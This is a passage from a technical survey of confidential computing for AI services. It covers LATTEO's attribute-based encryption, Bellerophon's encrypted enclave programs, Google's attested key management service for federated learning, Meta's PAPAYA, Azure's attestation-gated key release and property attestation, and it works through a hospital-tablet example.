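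Even if an attribute key is never stolen, it can still work after the facts it represents are no longer true. The coordinator attests an aggregator when the aggregator joins, and the protocols don't require another check. An aggregator that passed in January could still open requests in June, even if Intel had since published a flaw in its firmware. The coordinator's information may also be out of date, because it judges new aggregators using collateral that the provider sent when the coordinator joined.

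The dated attribute keys described earlier for ABE in general would help with both problems. They suit LATTEO's structure because the coordinator could attest its aggregators again before passing on each new key.

Like basic ABE, LATTEO's encryption lacks forward secrecy, so someone who steals an attribute key can also decrypt any C₁ and C₂ they recorded earlier. QUIC gives some protection because it uses its own temporary keys, so an eavesdropper on the hospital's Wi-Fi would record only encrypted QUIC packets. But a host that intercepts the connection can act as its endpoint, remove the QUIC encryption, and keep C₁ and C₂. To prevent this, the tablet would have to confirm that the connection ends inside the enclave, a check that LATTEO was meant to make unnecessary.

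### What the security proof covers

Kumar and colleagues prove LATTEO secure in the universal composability framework, which compares a protocol with an ideal version where a perfectly trustworthy party does the sensitive work. If no outside observer can tell the two apart, the real protocol is as secure as the ideal one, even when it runs alongside other protocols.

LATTEO's proof relies on an ideal version in which enclaves never leak their contents and the host can't return them to an earlier state. The ideal enclave also takes the program keys directly from an internal table, and the attestation of aggregators happens inside it. The proof therefore assumes that attestation works, and doesn't establish whether the second RA-TLS connection prevents enclave swapping or whether the coordinator could admit the wrong machine.

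The ideal version of ABE is also weaker than real ABE because it checks that somebody has valid keys for the required attributes, but not that the keys belong to the same holder. Two machines could therefore decrypt data in this model by pooling their attributes. Chase and Chow's scheme prevents such pooling, but LATTEO's proof doesn't show that LATTEO does.

Kumar and colleagues state that the proof covers only the security of communication. It does not cover what a client might learn about other clients' data from the shared model that the aggregator returns. It also does not cover revocation, which Dougherty and colleagues include in their proof of APECS.

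LATTEO makes the fairly generous assumption that the provider is honest and the owners of the edge servers are "honest but curious", meaning they follow the protocol while trying to learn what they can. Many hosts would fit that description, but enclaves are usually used because a host might not follow the protocol.

LATTEO doesn't restrict who can be a client, however. The aggregator checks the signature on each update, but the client supplies the certificate, and anyone can have one. A stranger with the public key could send updates that damage the wound classifier, and the aggregator would add them to the shared model. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding a standard login based on tokens or certificates, which would require the hospital to register its 10,000 tablets.

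## Bellerophon: encrypted programs that need no verifier

In LATTEO, the provider and coordinator check quotes, but clients don't. In Bellerophon, the client encrypts the program so that only a genuine enclave that has loaded it correctly can decrypt it. Starting the program on an SGX machine therefore requires no quote or verifier.

The design dates from 2025. Jegan's doctoral dissertation, *Leveraging Execution Models for Designing Secure Services* (2025), describes a slightly different version from the paper by Jegan and colleagues. Cecchetti, a co-author of the paper, lists it as a preprint with no conference or journal.

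### Putting secrets in the program

Suppose the hospital writes a small program that searches each day's patient records for dangerous drug combinations. It runs at 3 a.m. on a rented machine and needs the password to the hospital's database. With ordinary attestation, the program can't contain the password because the host could read it. The hospital has to send the program, wait for it to start, check its quote and then send the password, so the hospital's verifier must be online at 3 a.m.

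With Bellerophon, the hospital can prepare everything the day before:

1. It picks a random symmetric key κ and uses it to encrypt the program, password included.
2. It adds a short unencrypted starter program.
3. It calculates H, the measurement that an enclave should have after loading the starter and the encrypted program.
4. It encrypts κ and H together with the machine's public key. The result is called the authenticator.

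The host stores this package and later starts it. The processor measures the starter and the encrypted program as they load. The starter then passes the authenticator to the *decryption enclave*, a program from the chip maker that runs on the same machine and has access to its private key. The decryption enclave recovers κ and H, and compares H with the starter's measurement from a local report. If they match, it returns κ over an encrypted channel, and the starter decrypts and runs the program. If the host has changed even one byte, the measurements differ and κ stays secret.

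In ordinary attestation, a remote verifier compares a signed measurement with a reference value. Here, the client supplies the reference value in advance and the comparison happens on the machine. The hospital can calculate H itself because it built the program.

The hospital receives no proof that the program ran. It could include a signing key in the package and check the signature on the results, which would be implicit attestation, as in LATTEO. The hospital also can't limit how often the host starts the package unless the program checks with an outside service.

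Jegan and colleagues acknowledge that PodArch, a 2015 design, encrypted programs in almost the same way. They say it did not address forward security or how to manage keys for many machines.

### Identities as public keys

With ordinary public-key encryption, the hospital would need a separate, certified public key for every machine. In *identity-based encryption*, a machine's name serves as its public key. Anyone can encrypt to that name using a single set of public parameters, and an authority with a master key creates the matching private key.

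*Hierarchical identity-based encryption* (HIBE) arranges identities in levels. Whoever holds the key for an identity can create keys for the identities below it. In Jegan and colleagues' example, AMD gives Amazon's cloud a key for the identity [AMD, AWS]. Amazon can then create a key for [AMD, AWS, machine 1], but not for another cloud's machines.

Bellerophon uses a HIBE scheme by Boneh, Boyen and Goh. Let I₁, I₂ and I₃ be numbers that represent AMD, AWS and machine 1. The group elements g, u, h₁, h₂ and h₃ are public, and S is AMD's secret master key. For a random number *r*, Amazon's key has three parts:

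A = S · (u · h₁^(I₁) · h₂^(I₂))^r

B = g^r

T = h₃^r

Amazon uses T to add the machine's name:

A′ = A · T^(I₃) = S · (u · h₁^(I₁) · h₂^(I₂) · h₃^(I₃))^r

The machine receives A′ and B but not T, so it can't remove its own name to get Amazon's key. Amazon must also use a different *r* for each machine. Otherwise, two machines could divide one machine's A′ by the other's, calculate T from the result and create keys for all of Amazon's machines.

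Like the attribute-based schemes described earlier, this scheme relies on pairings, so a large quantum computer could recover S. Its ciphertexts stay the same size no matter how many levels an identity has.

In Bellerophon itself, the chip maker creates each machine's key directly, and the identities have more parts:

| Part of the identity | Effect |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Only that maker can issue the key |
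| Firmware version | A machine with older firmware can't open the package |
| Processor identifier | Each machine has its own key, so a theft from one doesn't reveal the others |
| Cloud provider's signature key | Only machines that the provider accepts as its own can get the key |
| Time period | Keys go out of date |

The hospital downloads the public parameters once and asks the cloud provider for a machine's identity. If the provider invents an identity, no machine will have the matching key. But the provider could name a real machine with outdated firmware, so the hospital still has to know which version the maker currently recommends.

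### Issuing and replacing keys

A machine gets its key in a process called provisioning:

1. An enclave supplied by the chip maker opens a TLS connection to the maker's server.
2. The enclave proves that it knows a secret that the processor shares with the maker. This secret depends on the firmware version, so the machine can't claim a newer version than it has.
3. The maker sends the cloud provider a nonce, and the provider signs it to confirm that it owns the machine.
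4. The maker derives the machine's private key and sends it to the enclave, which stores it in the TPM.

This took 1.12 seconds with 10 ms of network delay. At about one second per machine, one processor core at the maker could provision 3,600 machines an hour.

To provide forward security, Jegan and colleagues recommend that each machine get a new key from the maker every day and derive another from it every ten minutes, deleting old keys as it goes. HIBE keys can be derived only down the hierarchy, so a machine with the noon key can calculate the 12:10 key but not the 11:50 key. If each key were one level below the last, the identity would have 144 extra levels by midnight, but a tree structure reduces this to about eight.

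Someone who steals the noon key can open packages encrypted for later that day, but not for the next day, because only the maker can create the next day's key. A client that wants a package to run at any time until 6 p.m. has to encrypt it for 6 p.m., so the noon key can open it even if the client made it at 9 a.m. Changing the key every ten minutes therefore protects only packages that have already expired. Machines also keep the previous period's key to allow for delays, and someone who stole both keys could open slightly older packages.

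Some packages have to last longer than a day. Before the daily change, another enclave on the machine can decrypt each authenticator and encrypt it again for the next day. Each renewal takes about 30 ms, so renewing 1,000 packages takes about half a minute. But renewal doesn't change the program or its password, so an attacker who breaks into the machine weeks later could still recover a password that the hospital sent at the start. Jegan and colleagues suggest limiting the number of renewals. Once a package reached the limit, the client would have to send a new one with new secrets.

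Bellerophon uses the TPM because SGX normally stores such keys on disk in encrypted form, where a host could copy them before each change and try to decrypt the copies later. The TPM overwrites the old key, which leaves nothing to copy. A dishonest provider could still take a machine offline to stop it from deleting its key, but breaking that key would expose only packages for that machine and day.

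### Choosing a machine later

In the scheme described so far, the hospital has to choose a machine in advance, which doesn't suit a cloud where any of 50 machines might be free. Bellerophon therefore adds a load balancer that runs in its own enclave. The hospital encrypts the package for the balancer, and the cloud provider tells the balancer which machine should run it. The balancer decrypts the authenticator, confirms that the new machine has the same firmware version and owner, and encrypts the authenticator for that machine. This takes 12 ms for a short identity, plus 1 to 1.5 ms for each further level.

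The provider controls where each package is sent. Jegan and colleagues acknowledge that if one machine's key leaks, an attacker can therefore have the balancer redirect any package to that machine and then decrypt it. This means separate machine keys give less protection than they seem to. LATTEO has a similar problem with its shared attribute keys, but in Bellerophon, once the maker knows about the theft, it can end the exposure by refusing to renew the stolen key the next day.

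Herwig's Lambada is a platform for confidential serverless functions in which each function's enclave generates its own keys. The platform routes data to the enclave using proxy re-encryption, which converts data from one key to another without decrypting it. This design does not rely on a central enclave to hand out keys.

### How much time it saves

Jegan and colleagues built a prototype on SGX. Their main result is that Bellerophon reduces start-up latency by 94% for a 40-megabyte program when the verifier is 10 ms away. That figure covers only the attestation step. Both methods also have to create the enclave, which takes about 340 ms at this size.

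| Test, with 10 ms of delay in each direction | Ordinary attestation | Bellerophon | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MB program, attestation or decryption only | About 400 ms | 25 ms | 94% |
| 40 MB program, including enclave creation | About 740 ms | 365 ms | 51% |
| Small serverless function, attestation or decryption only | 212 ms | 27 ms | 87% |

The paper's introduction describes the 10 ms as a round trip, but its measurements match 10 ms each way. With a 10 ms round trip, the reduction would be about 92%.

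The first two rows compare Bellerophon with Intel's discontinued EPID scheme, which needs more messages than newer schemes. The serverless test is more useful because it uses ECDSA attestation. Jegan and colleagues adapted an existing framework that keeps one enclave running and resets it between functions. For the 38 ms function mentioned earlier, the total time fell from 250 to 65 ms. Even with no network delay, Bellerophon took 27 ms, compared with 132 ms for ECDSA.

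Encryption adds little to the wait. Opening the authenticator takes 4 ms regardless of the program's size, and ordinary symmetric decryption of the program takes most of the remaining time.

Bellerophon also reduces how much code clients must trust. The decryption enclave has 1,257 lines, and the paper gives a total of 38,600, although the components it lists add up to 37,685. Intel's SGX software, including a verifier, has 74,418 lines, not counting a secret manager. The comparison somewhat favors Bellerophon because its 1,107-line provisioning server is a prototype of a service that every machine would depend on daily.

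AI services usually run in confidential virtual machines, where the savings would matter less because, as Jegan concedes, these machines start so slowly that the delay from ordinary attestation may not be significant. The paper explains how to adapt Bellerophon to TDX and SEV-SNP but reports no tests on either. Both versions would bring back some quote checking, because the virtual machine would have to verify the decryption enclave's signed report. It could do this locally with certificates that the cloud provider has stored.

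### What the chip maker and the cloud have to do

Bellerophon needs no new processor features, but a cloud provider couldn't introduce it alone. The chip maker would have to write and sign the new enclaves, run the provisioning service and protect the master key. Every machine would also need a tamper-proof TPM.

Jegan and colleagues argue that their design avoids the problems that led Intel to drop EPID, because clients don't contact the maker for each check. But machines still have to contact the maker every day. If the maker's service failed at the daily key change and stayed down, the machines couldn't open new packages. The maker could let the cloud provider issue the daily keys, but clients would then have to trust the provider with them.

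Bellerophon also gives the maker more power than ordinary attestation does. A dishonest maker can already certify a fake enclave, but it has to do so before the client sends its secrets. With Bellerophon's master key, it could decrypt packages recorded months earlier, even if the machines' keys have since changed, because it can recreate the key for any machine and any day.

The cloud provider has the packages and the maker can create the keys, so the design is secure only if they don't cooperate. This excludes clouds that make their own enclave hardware, such as Amazon with its Nitro system, since one company would have both. The paper also doesn't analyze theft of the maker's master key, which would expose every client.

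Unlike the Excalibur and LATTEO papers, the Bellerophon paper offers no formal proof. Jegan and colleagues argue, for example, that an attacker gains nothing by submitting altered authenticators because the decryption enclave never reveals the result of a failed decryption. But the attacker could still learn whether decryption succeeded, and attacks on other encryption systems have exploited that information.

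### From one client's program to a shared AI service

Bellerophon suits the hospital's nightly job because the hospital wrote the program, knows its measurement and wants it to start without supervision. The AI company, by contrast, starts its own summarising program and then serves thousands of tablets for days. Saving a fraction of a second at launch matters little when loading a model can take minutes, and encrypting the program wouldn't let the tablets check that it was safe.

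The serverless version comes closer to what an AI service needs. Its authenticator contains an extra value, φ, so that an enclave that is already running can open new material. A tablet could

1. encrypt a note with κ,
2. set H to the measurement of the approved summarising program and φ to the hash of the encrypted note, and
3. encrypt κ, H and φ for the load balancer.

The summarising program would hash the note it received and request κ from the decryption enclave. It would get κ only if both its own measurement and the note's hash matched. This is data-centric attestation with a measurement check for every note. One advantage over LATTEO, whose aggregators hold the attribute key themselves, is that the machine's key stays in the decryption enclave. A bug in the summarising program could therefore expose the notes it handled but wouldn't directly reveal that key.

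The AI company would have to give the tablets a trustworthy source for H, such as a transparency log of software that outsiders can rebuild, because the tablets didn't build the summarising program. It would also have to handle software updates. Each authenticator contains one exact measurement, so a note that a tablet encrypted before an update would fail to open afterwards. Excalibur avoids this by giving the old and new versions the same attribute.

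The tablets would also need a way to receive private replies, perhaps with a second key inside the encrypted note. Bellerophon checks only the CPU's enclave, so the summarising program would still have to attest the GPU before sending it patient data.

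## Key services that release data only to approved programs

In Bellerophon, an enclave on each machine controls whether a program gets a decryption key. In Google's confidential federated computations, a central key management service (KMS), which itself runs in enclaves, controls this instead. Excalibur avoids a similar service because it would have to take part whenever someone sealed or unsealed data. In Google's system, devices encrypt with a public key, so they don't need the service to seal data. Programs still need it to decrypt, so it can record how often they have used the data.

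*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design and calls the KMS a ledger. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announces a version for analysing data from users' devices. One early task was to find words that Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, didn't know, and Google reports identifying 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes adding language models to the analysis, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same KMS to train Gboard's own models.

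### From upload to result

Suppose the AI company wants to know what kinds of note the hospital's tablets send, such as discharge letters or medication changes, but the hospital doesn't want the company to read them. With Google's design:

1. Each tablet selects only the data that the task needs.
2. It downloads the KMS's public key, evidence that the key comes from approved software in a genuine enclave, and an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process the data.
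3. It encrypts the data, attaches the policy and uploads both to ordinary storage.
4. Later, the company starts the programs in enclaves. The KMS checks their quotes against the policy and gives decryption keys to those that match.
5. The programs sort the notes into categories, count them and add random noise to the totals. Any data that passes between enclaves stays encrypted.
6. The last program releases the noisy totals.

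The upload uses hybrid encryption, so the key management service decrypts only short symmetric keys, and its work doesn't grow with the size of the upload. In Eichner and colleagues' version, the policy is "associated data", which anyone can read. Changing it makes decryption fail, so the company can't replace the policy with a more permissive one.

The software that schedules jobs and moves files runs outside the enclaves. A dishonest operator could use it to delay the work, but it only handles encrypted data.

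Cheu and colleagues used this process to find out what people record with Google's Recorder app. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters sorted transcripts by topic inside AMD enclaves, and analysts saw only the noisy distribution of topics. The model ran on CPUs, and GPU support was still in development.

### How outsiders can check the programs

The second flow lets people verify which programs the KMS will approve:

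1. Google signs each version of the KMS software and publishes the signature in a transparency log.
2. It does the same for each access policy, which identifies the permitted programs by their hashes.
3. Before uploading, a device checks proofs that the KMS software and the policy are both in the log.
4. Anyone can watch the log, build the programs from their open-source code and compare the hashes.

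In the original version, devices compared the software and policy with a list of approved hashes and kept a local record of what they had accepted, so an auditor might have had to examine every device to find every policy in use. With the log, an auditor doesn't need access to any device. Google uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit. Devices could also require an outside auditor's signature on each policy, but Eichner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the production system did not yet do this.

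The language model's weights and instructions can stay secret, because they load when the program starts and aren't included in the policy. Google relies on the noise to limit what the results reveal, whatever the model does with each upload. This works only if the model handles uploads one at a time and carries nothing over, so the published code resets it after each one. The hospital could therefore check how much the totals might reveal about one note, but not what the company had asked the model to look for.

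### What an access policy contains

Cheu and colleagues' policies have three layers:

- The *top-level policy* lists every pipeline that may use the data. A pipeline is a series of programs that turns uploads into a result.
- A *logical pipeline policy* lists the permitted versions of one pipeline.
- A *pipeline variant policy* describes one version: its programs, the order in which data passes through them, and their privacy settings.

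Here is a simplified policy for the hospital, based on Cheu and colleagues' example:

```
pipelines:
  "sort-and-count-notes":
    version 1:
      reads:    0 (uploads), 1 (partial counts)
      writes:   1 (partial counts), 2 (noisy totals)
      program:  hash of the approved software
      settings: ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁸, use each upload once
    version 2:
      same rules, hash of the updated software
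```

The numbers 0, 1 and 2 label the data at each stage. Many enclaves read the uploads and produce partial counts. One enclave then combines the partial counts, adds the noise and releases the totals.

The middle layer helps with software updates because the company can publish a policy that lists versions 1 and 2, then switch between them without changing what the tablets attach to their data. Google's policies are stricter than Excalibur's attributes because they name exact programs, so version 3 could never open notes that tablets uploaded under the policy for versions 1 and 2.

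For model training, the policy contains the full text of a Python program and the hashes of the software that runs it. One enclave runs the program, attests other enclaves, and then shares the work among them. Because the policy is published in the log, outsiders can read the program to see how it protects the data.

### Why the service keeps records

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one contribution to the data. If two datasets differ in only one contribution, the probability of any set of results can differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ.

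With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Programs usually achieve this by capping each contribution's effect on the result and then adding random noise. In Cheu and colleagues' system, a contribution is one upload, so someone whose device uploads every day has less protection overall than ε for a single upload suggests.

Repeating the calculation can undo the protection that noise provides. Suppose 40 notes mention a rare disease and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. One noisy count reveals little about any single note. But if the company ran the count 100 times with new noise and averaged the results, the standard deviation of the average would be only 10/√100 = 1. Using the same noise every time wouldn't help, because the company could run the count with and without a particular note and subtract the results to cancel the noise.

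The KMS therefore keeps a record of use for each pipeline, and a program can release a result only if it updates that record. The record can be very short. For example, it can be a date, with no uses left for any data from before it.

A dishonest host might attempt a rollback attack, restoring the KMS to a copy from before the last count. It could also run two copies, each with no record of what the other had approved. To prevent both, Google keeps the records and the private keys together in the memory of several enclaves, which use the Raft protocol to agree on every change. If one enclave fails, the others keep running. If the operator restarts them all to clear the records, the keys are erased too, and nobody can decrypt the uploads.

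Programs also have to recover from crashes without being able to release the same result again. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every 10 rounds of training and saves encrypted recovery data after every round. If it crashes in round 206, it can resume from the data saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't go back further, because it would then release another version of the round-200 model with different noise.

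Plain attribute-based encryption (ABE) can't limit use in this way. A machine with a suitable attribute key can decrypt the same note a thousand times without contacting anyone. Its enclave could keep a count, but the host could restore an earlier value, and the count wouldn't be shared with the other 49 machines anyway.

Usage limits also don't stop an operator from adding fake uploads. Cheu and colleagues show how this could reveal a person's value when a program chooses its own cap on contributions. Suppose the program sets the cap at the 83rd percentile of the data, without noise, and the operator wants to know whether Alice's value is 1 or 2. The operator mixes her upload with 82 fake ones with value 1 and 17 with value 2. The 83rd smallest of the 100 values is then Alice's, so the cap equals her value. Their program prevents this by choosing the cap with differential privacy too. It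 uses separate uploads for choosing the cap and for the final count.

### Expiry without a trusted clock

Each KMS key has an expiry date, after which the KMS erases the private key. Every upload that depends on that key then becomes unreadable, including any copies the operator made. The KMS can also discard the records of how programs used those uploads. It withholds an upload's key if that key would expire before the one protecting the output, which stops a pipeline from accidentally keeping data past its expiry date in intermediate files.

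The KMS has to get the time from the host, which could supply a false one. The KMS stores the latest time it has received and never moves its clock backwards. If the host's clock is far behind, new keys have already expired by the time devices receive them, so the devices won't upload. If the clock is far ahead, the new keys aren't valid yet, and the KMS erases older keys too soon. An operator that wants to collect data therefore has good reason to supply the right time.

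That reason no longer applies once the data has arrived. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could then supply outdated times to keep the uploads readable for longer. The KMS would still enforce the limits on use, so a device can rely on those limits more than on the expiry date.

### One upload and one attestation

In Google's older form of federated learning, phones calculated the model updates themselves. The server picked a group of phones for each round, and to take part, each phone needed Wi-Fi, external power and enough battery.

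With the KMS, a phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. The phone can then be offline for the weeks of training, and the enclaves that will process its data don't have to be running when it uploads.

The phone attests only the KMS, which then attests the other enclaves. For the hospital, the total number of checks would be the same as with a shared verifier. Tablets can download the key, evidence and policy from an ordinary content delivery network, so they can upload even when the KMS is briefly unavailable.

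The drawback is that more sensitive data leaves the device. Phones used to send updates calculated from their training data, but now they send the data itself, encrypted. If an enclave failed, an attacker could get the original text instead of having to reconstruct it from an update.

Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a way to add cryptographic protection for some tasks using secure aggregation, which reveals only the combined total of many devices' contributions. Earlier versions of secure aggregation required devices to stay online for several rounds of messages, but this one needs only one message from each device, so it fits the upload-once design.

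### What changed for Gboard

Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese language model. Each system ran 3,000 rounds of training with 6,500 contributions per round, or 19.5 million in total.

The older system took 38 days. Of the 35.5 million devices available at some point in that period, only 8.5 million contributed. 20.5 million never received work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished, for example because someone unplugged the phone. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Most available devices that didn't upload had no suitable data.

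On average, each contributing device took part about 2.3 times in the older system, while each upload was needed only 1.1 times in the new one. A model can reveal more about someone if their data is used repeatedly in training, especially in rounds close together. Because all the uploads are available before training starts, the program can use each one about equally often and space its uses as far apart as possible.

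The researchers measured the effect on an English model. They used zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), where a smaller number means stronger privacy. The first three rows below compare the systems after 5,000 rounds, and the last two come from a live test.

| English model | Older system | With the KMS |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that used one device's data | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
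| Noise level needed for a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| zCDP of the model in the live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time for that model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The live test had 3.5 million devices in each group. People typed at about the same speed with either model and corrected Gboard's suggestions about as often. The paper's abstract says that the new system lets Google train more accurate models, but this test showed similar usability with one-third of the older model's privacy budget. The budget comparison seems fair, since the researchers recalculated the older model's budget for the same privacy method.

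The improvement in privacy comes mainly from scheduling, which any server with all the data could do. The enclaves and KMS matter because they let Google collect the data without being able to read it. The results come from small models of up to 10 million parameters, and the researchers tried only one training configuration for each. They expect much larger models would need GPUs and faster communication between enclaves.

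The program must also finish before the keys expire. If keys last 30 days and the company spends six days collecting uploads, the program has 24 days to produce its results. Waiting for more devices would leave less time for training.

### Meta's PAPAYA: a session for each device

Meta's analytics system, PAPAYA, also uses enclaves, but each phone verifies the enclave that will process its data. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Each query has its own SGX enclave. A phone downloads the query, calculates its answer and checks the enclave's quote, which also covers the enclave's part of a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The phone uses the resulting secret to encrypt its answer. The enclave adds the answer to a running total and discards the original. Once enough phones have reported, the enclave adds noise to the total and releases it.

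Srinivas and colleagues tested PAPAYA on nearly 100 million Android phones and compared the data it processed with a complete set they collected separately for the test. PAPAYA had processed about 85% of the data after 16 hours, 90% after a day and more than 96% after four days. The timing mostly depended on how often phones checked in, which was every 14 to 16 hours.

Checking an enclave for every query evidently doesn't prevent high coverage when the phone's task is short, so much of Gboard's improvement may come from giving phones less work rather than from fewer attestations. Checking for every query suits PAPAYA's analytics tasks because each phone answers a query only once. Training would require the phones to return for many rounds, or the enclave to keep their data.

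Because PAPAYA discards each answer at once, it also has no store of individual uploads for an attacker to decrypt later. But the enclave has to be available while phones report, which can take days, so it saves encrypted snapshots that let another enclave take over after a crash. PAPAYA also has weaker limits on repeated questions. It divides a query's privacy budget among that query's releases, but Meta relies on its analysts not to keep asking about the same data.

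### One key for many GPU machines

A key service can also handle requests that need an immediate answer. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (September 2024) describes a planned service in which all clients encrypt their prompts with the same public key, and any approved GPU machine can decrypt them. A machine gets the private key only after it passes attestation, which makes this a form of *attestation-gated key release*.

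For the hospital, it would work as follows:

1. A tablet gets the current public key, with evidence that an attested KMS created it and that a logged policy controls its release.
2. The tablet encrypts a note with Hybrid Public Key Encryption, which uses new random values each time, and sends it to the load balancer.
3. The balancer, which can't read the note, forwards it to any free machine.
4. If that machine doesn't have the private key yet, it sends its evidence to Microsoft's attestation service and gets a token.
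5. The KMS checks the token against the policy and sends the private key, encrypted so that only that machine can use it.
6. The machine decrypts the note, runs the model and encrypts the summary for the tablet.

Microsoft chose this design because a direct TLS connection to each enclave would interfere with load balancing. The design also reduces the number of attestations. If the KMS changed the key once a day, the 50 machines would need 50 key releases a day, while the tablets might send 200,000 notes.

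But the shared private key has the same weakness as LATTEO's shared attribute keys. If someone steals it from one machine, they can read notes meant for any machine that shares it. Frequent key changes limit the damage.

Microsoft's clients also have less control over later changes than Google's. A Google policy fixes the list of programs when the device uploads its data. Microsoft can update its software at any time, for instance to fix an urgent flaw, as long as it records the new version in a public log first. This suits a live service, which can't practically wait for every customer to approve a fix, but a customer may learn about a bad update only after using it. Some of the model software is also proprietary, so outsiders can't always read the code. In those cases, Microsoft would rely on restrictions such as limits on the program's network access.

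### What the release policy has to check

A key management service (KMS) protects data only as well as its release policies do. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a policy that releases a key to any SGX enclave whose software is signed by a particular developer. Microsoft's guide for AMD machines gives conditions such as a genuine SEV-SNP processor and a virtual machine that complies with Azure's rules. Those conditions identify the platform but not the program running on it, so a policy for patients' notes would also have to check the program.

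Even the virtual machine's measurement may not be specific enough to identify a single program. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* notes that Kubernetes often starts several programs on one virtual machine after the machine has launched. These programs share the machine's quote, so a service that checked only the launch measurement might give one program's key to another. Azure's design addresses this by measuring a list of permitted containers and their settings, and software on the machine blocks anything else from starting.

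The same method can protect the model's owner. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a company that ships its model in encrypted form to a machine, which receives the key only after its CPU and GPU pass attestation. The machine's operator can then run the model without being able to copy it.

### A key service or attribute keys

With ABE, a machine contacts the issuer once and can then decrypt on its own until its attribute key expires. In Google's design, a program has to ask the KMS for keys each time it processes new uploads. Azure is in between, because a machine contacts the KMS only when the shared key changes.

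| | Google's KMS | Azure's shared key | ABE |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a machine needs the service | Whenever it processes new uploads | When the key changes | When it needs a new attribute key |
| What a client can approve | Exact programs and settings | Software in a public log | Any machine with the right attributes |
| Central limit on repeated use | Yes | No | No |
| When excluding a machine takes effect | At its next request | When clients switch to a new key | When clients stop using attributes that its key satisfies |

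Google's KMS can refuse a machine as soon as a problem is reported, whereas ABE usually can't exclude it until its key expires. Faulty software is harder to exclude. If the hospital's policy approves a program that later proves flawed, the policy stays attached to the notes, and a dishonest operator could still run that program. The KMS would have to erase the keys, which would also make the notes unreadable to every other program.

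A key management service (KMS) that erases keys protects better against later theft than attribute-based encryption (ABE) does. Someone who breaks into the KMS in December can't read data whose keys it erased in June. With ABE, a stolen master key can open everything clients have ever encrypted under the matching public key.

These schemes depend on the key service staying available. A nightly count of the hospital's notes could wait an hour for the KMS to recover. An aggregator in a hospital basement with an unreliable internet connection would do better with an attribute key, as in LATTEO, because it could keep decrypting while disconnected. For live summaries, Azure's arrangement avoids contacting the KMS for every note but loses the central count of uses. That count matters less when each note needs only one answer, which goes back to the tablet that sent it.

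## Attesting to properties of code, data and models

A measurement identifies a program, but a client usually wants to know about the program's properties, such as whether it can leak patients' notes or how well its model did on a medical test. *Property attestation* gives the client a signed claim about such a property instead of a hash to interpret. The AI company can then change its software, or keep it secret, as long as the claim stays true.

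### From hashes to properties

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble proposed using TPMs to attest to a platform's properties. They worried that media companies would approve the hashes of a few mainstream operating systems and lock out Linux users, because nobody could examine every possible configuration. They also identified the problems with exposed configurations and software updates that Excalibur later addressed.

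In their solution, a trusted third party examines a configuration S₀ and signs a certificate that S₀ has the property P. Excalibur's certifiers do much the same when they link a measurement to an attribute. In one version of the solution, the TPM checks that the certificate matches the machine's configuration, then signs only P and the client's nonce. Another version needs no new hardware. The machine withholds its ordinary quote and the certificate from the client, and instead sends a zero-knowledge proof that both are valid and refer to the same S₀.

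Sadeghi and Stüble leave open in their paper how the third party can tell that S₀ has P, though they suggest something like a formal security evaluation. They thought it difficult, if not impossible, for a machine to determine its own properties. The third party also needs a way to withdraw a certificate when somebody finds a bug. Sadeghi and Stüble call short validity periods a simple but unsatisfying answer.

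Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, in *Logical Attestation* (2011), describe Nexus, an operating system that replaces some of these certificates with automatic analysis. Its claims have the form "P says S", so a reader always knows who made them. In one example, a program wants to open a confidential file but must have no way of passing it to the disk or the network. A company could vouch for the program's hash:

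Company says isTrustworthy(Client)

Alternatively, an analysis program running as process 30 could trace which other processes the reader, process 12, can communicate with:

process 30 says ¬hasPath(process 12, Filesystem)

process 30 says ¬hasPath(process 12, Nameserver)

The symbol ¬ means "not". The analysis works even for a program nobody has certified. But the file's owner has to trust the analysis program, and someone still has to decide that a process without these two paths is safe. Claims can also go out of date, as when a user who was below 80% of a storage quota saves more files. Checking claims took about 1 ms in a test application, and far less when Nexus could reuse an earlier proof.

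### Checking a program that clients never see

The AI company may refuse to publish its summarising program. *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) proposes a small public enclave that checks the secret program before running it. The tablets attest the public enclave in the ordinary way and rely on it to enforce a privacy policy.

A full mathematical proof that a program obeys a policy can be a thousand times larger than the program. Liu and colleagues avoid this by having the company's compiler do most of the work:

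1. The compiler inserts a short check before each risky instruction. Before a write to memory, for example, the check confirms that the address is inside the enclave. The compiler also lists every address that the program may jump to indirectly.
2. The public enclave receives the program over an encrypted channel and follows every path through it. If a check is missing, or a jump could skip one, it rejects the program.
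3. The inserted checks stop the program if it breaks a rule while running.

Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the enclave looks for the checks itself.

| What the policy restricts | How the system enforces it |
|---|---|
| Messages leaving the enclave | It permits only certain system calls, encrypts the output and pads it to a fixed length |
| Writes to outside memory | Checks on addresses and on the stack pointer |
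| Changes to the program's code or the enclave's critical data | Checks on every write |
| Jumps that avoid the checks | A list of permitted targets and a protected copy of return addresses |
| Side channels that rely on interrupts | The program stops if interrupts become too frequent |

The policy can also limit how much an answer reveals. A drug company could search a hospital's records with a secret algorithm and receive a single bit indicating whether the hospital has suitable patients for a trial.

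Programs ran 20% slower on average with every policy switched on, and about 10% slower without the side-channel protection. The public enclave has about 2,000 lines of its own code, so outsiders could realistically review it.

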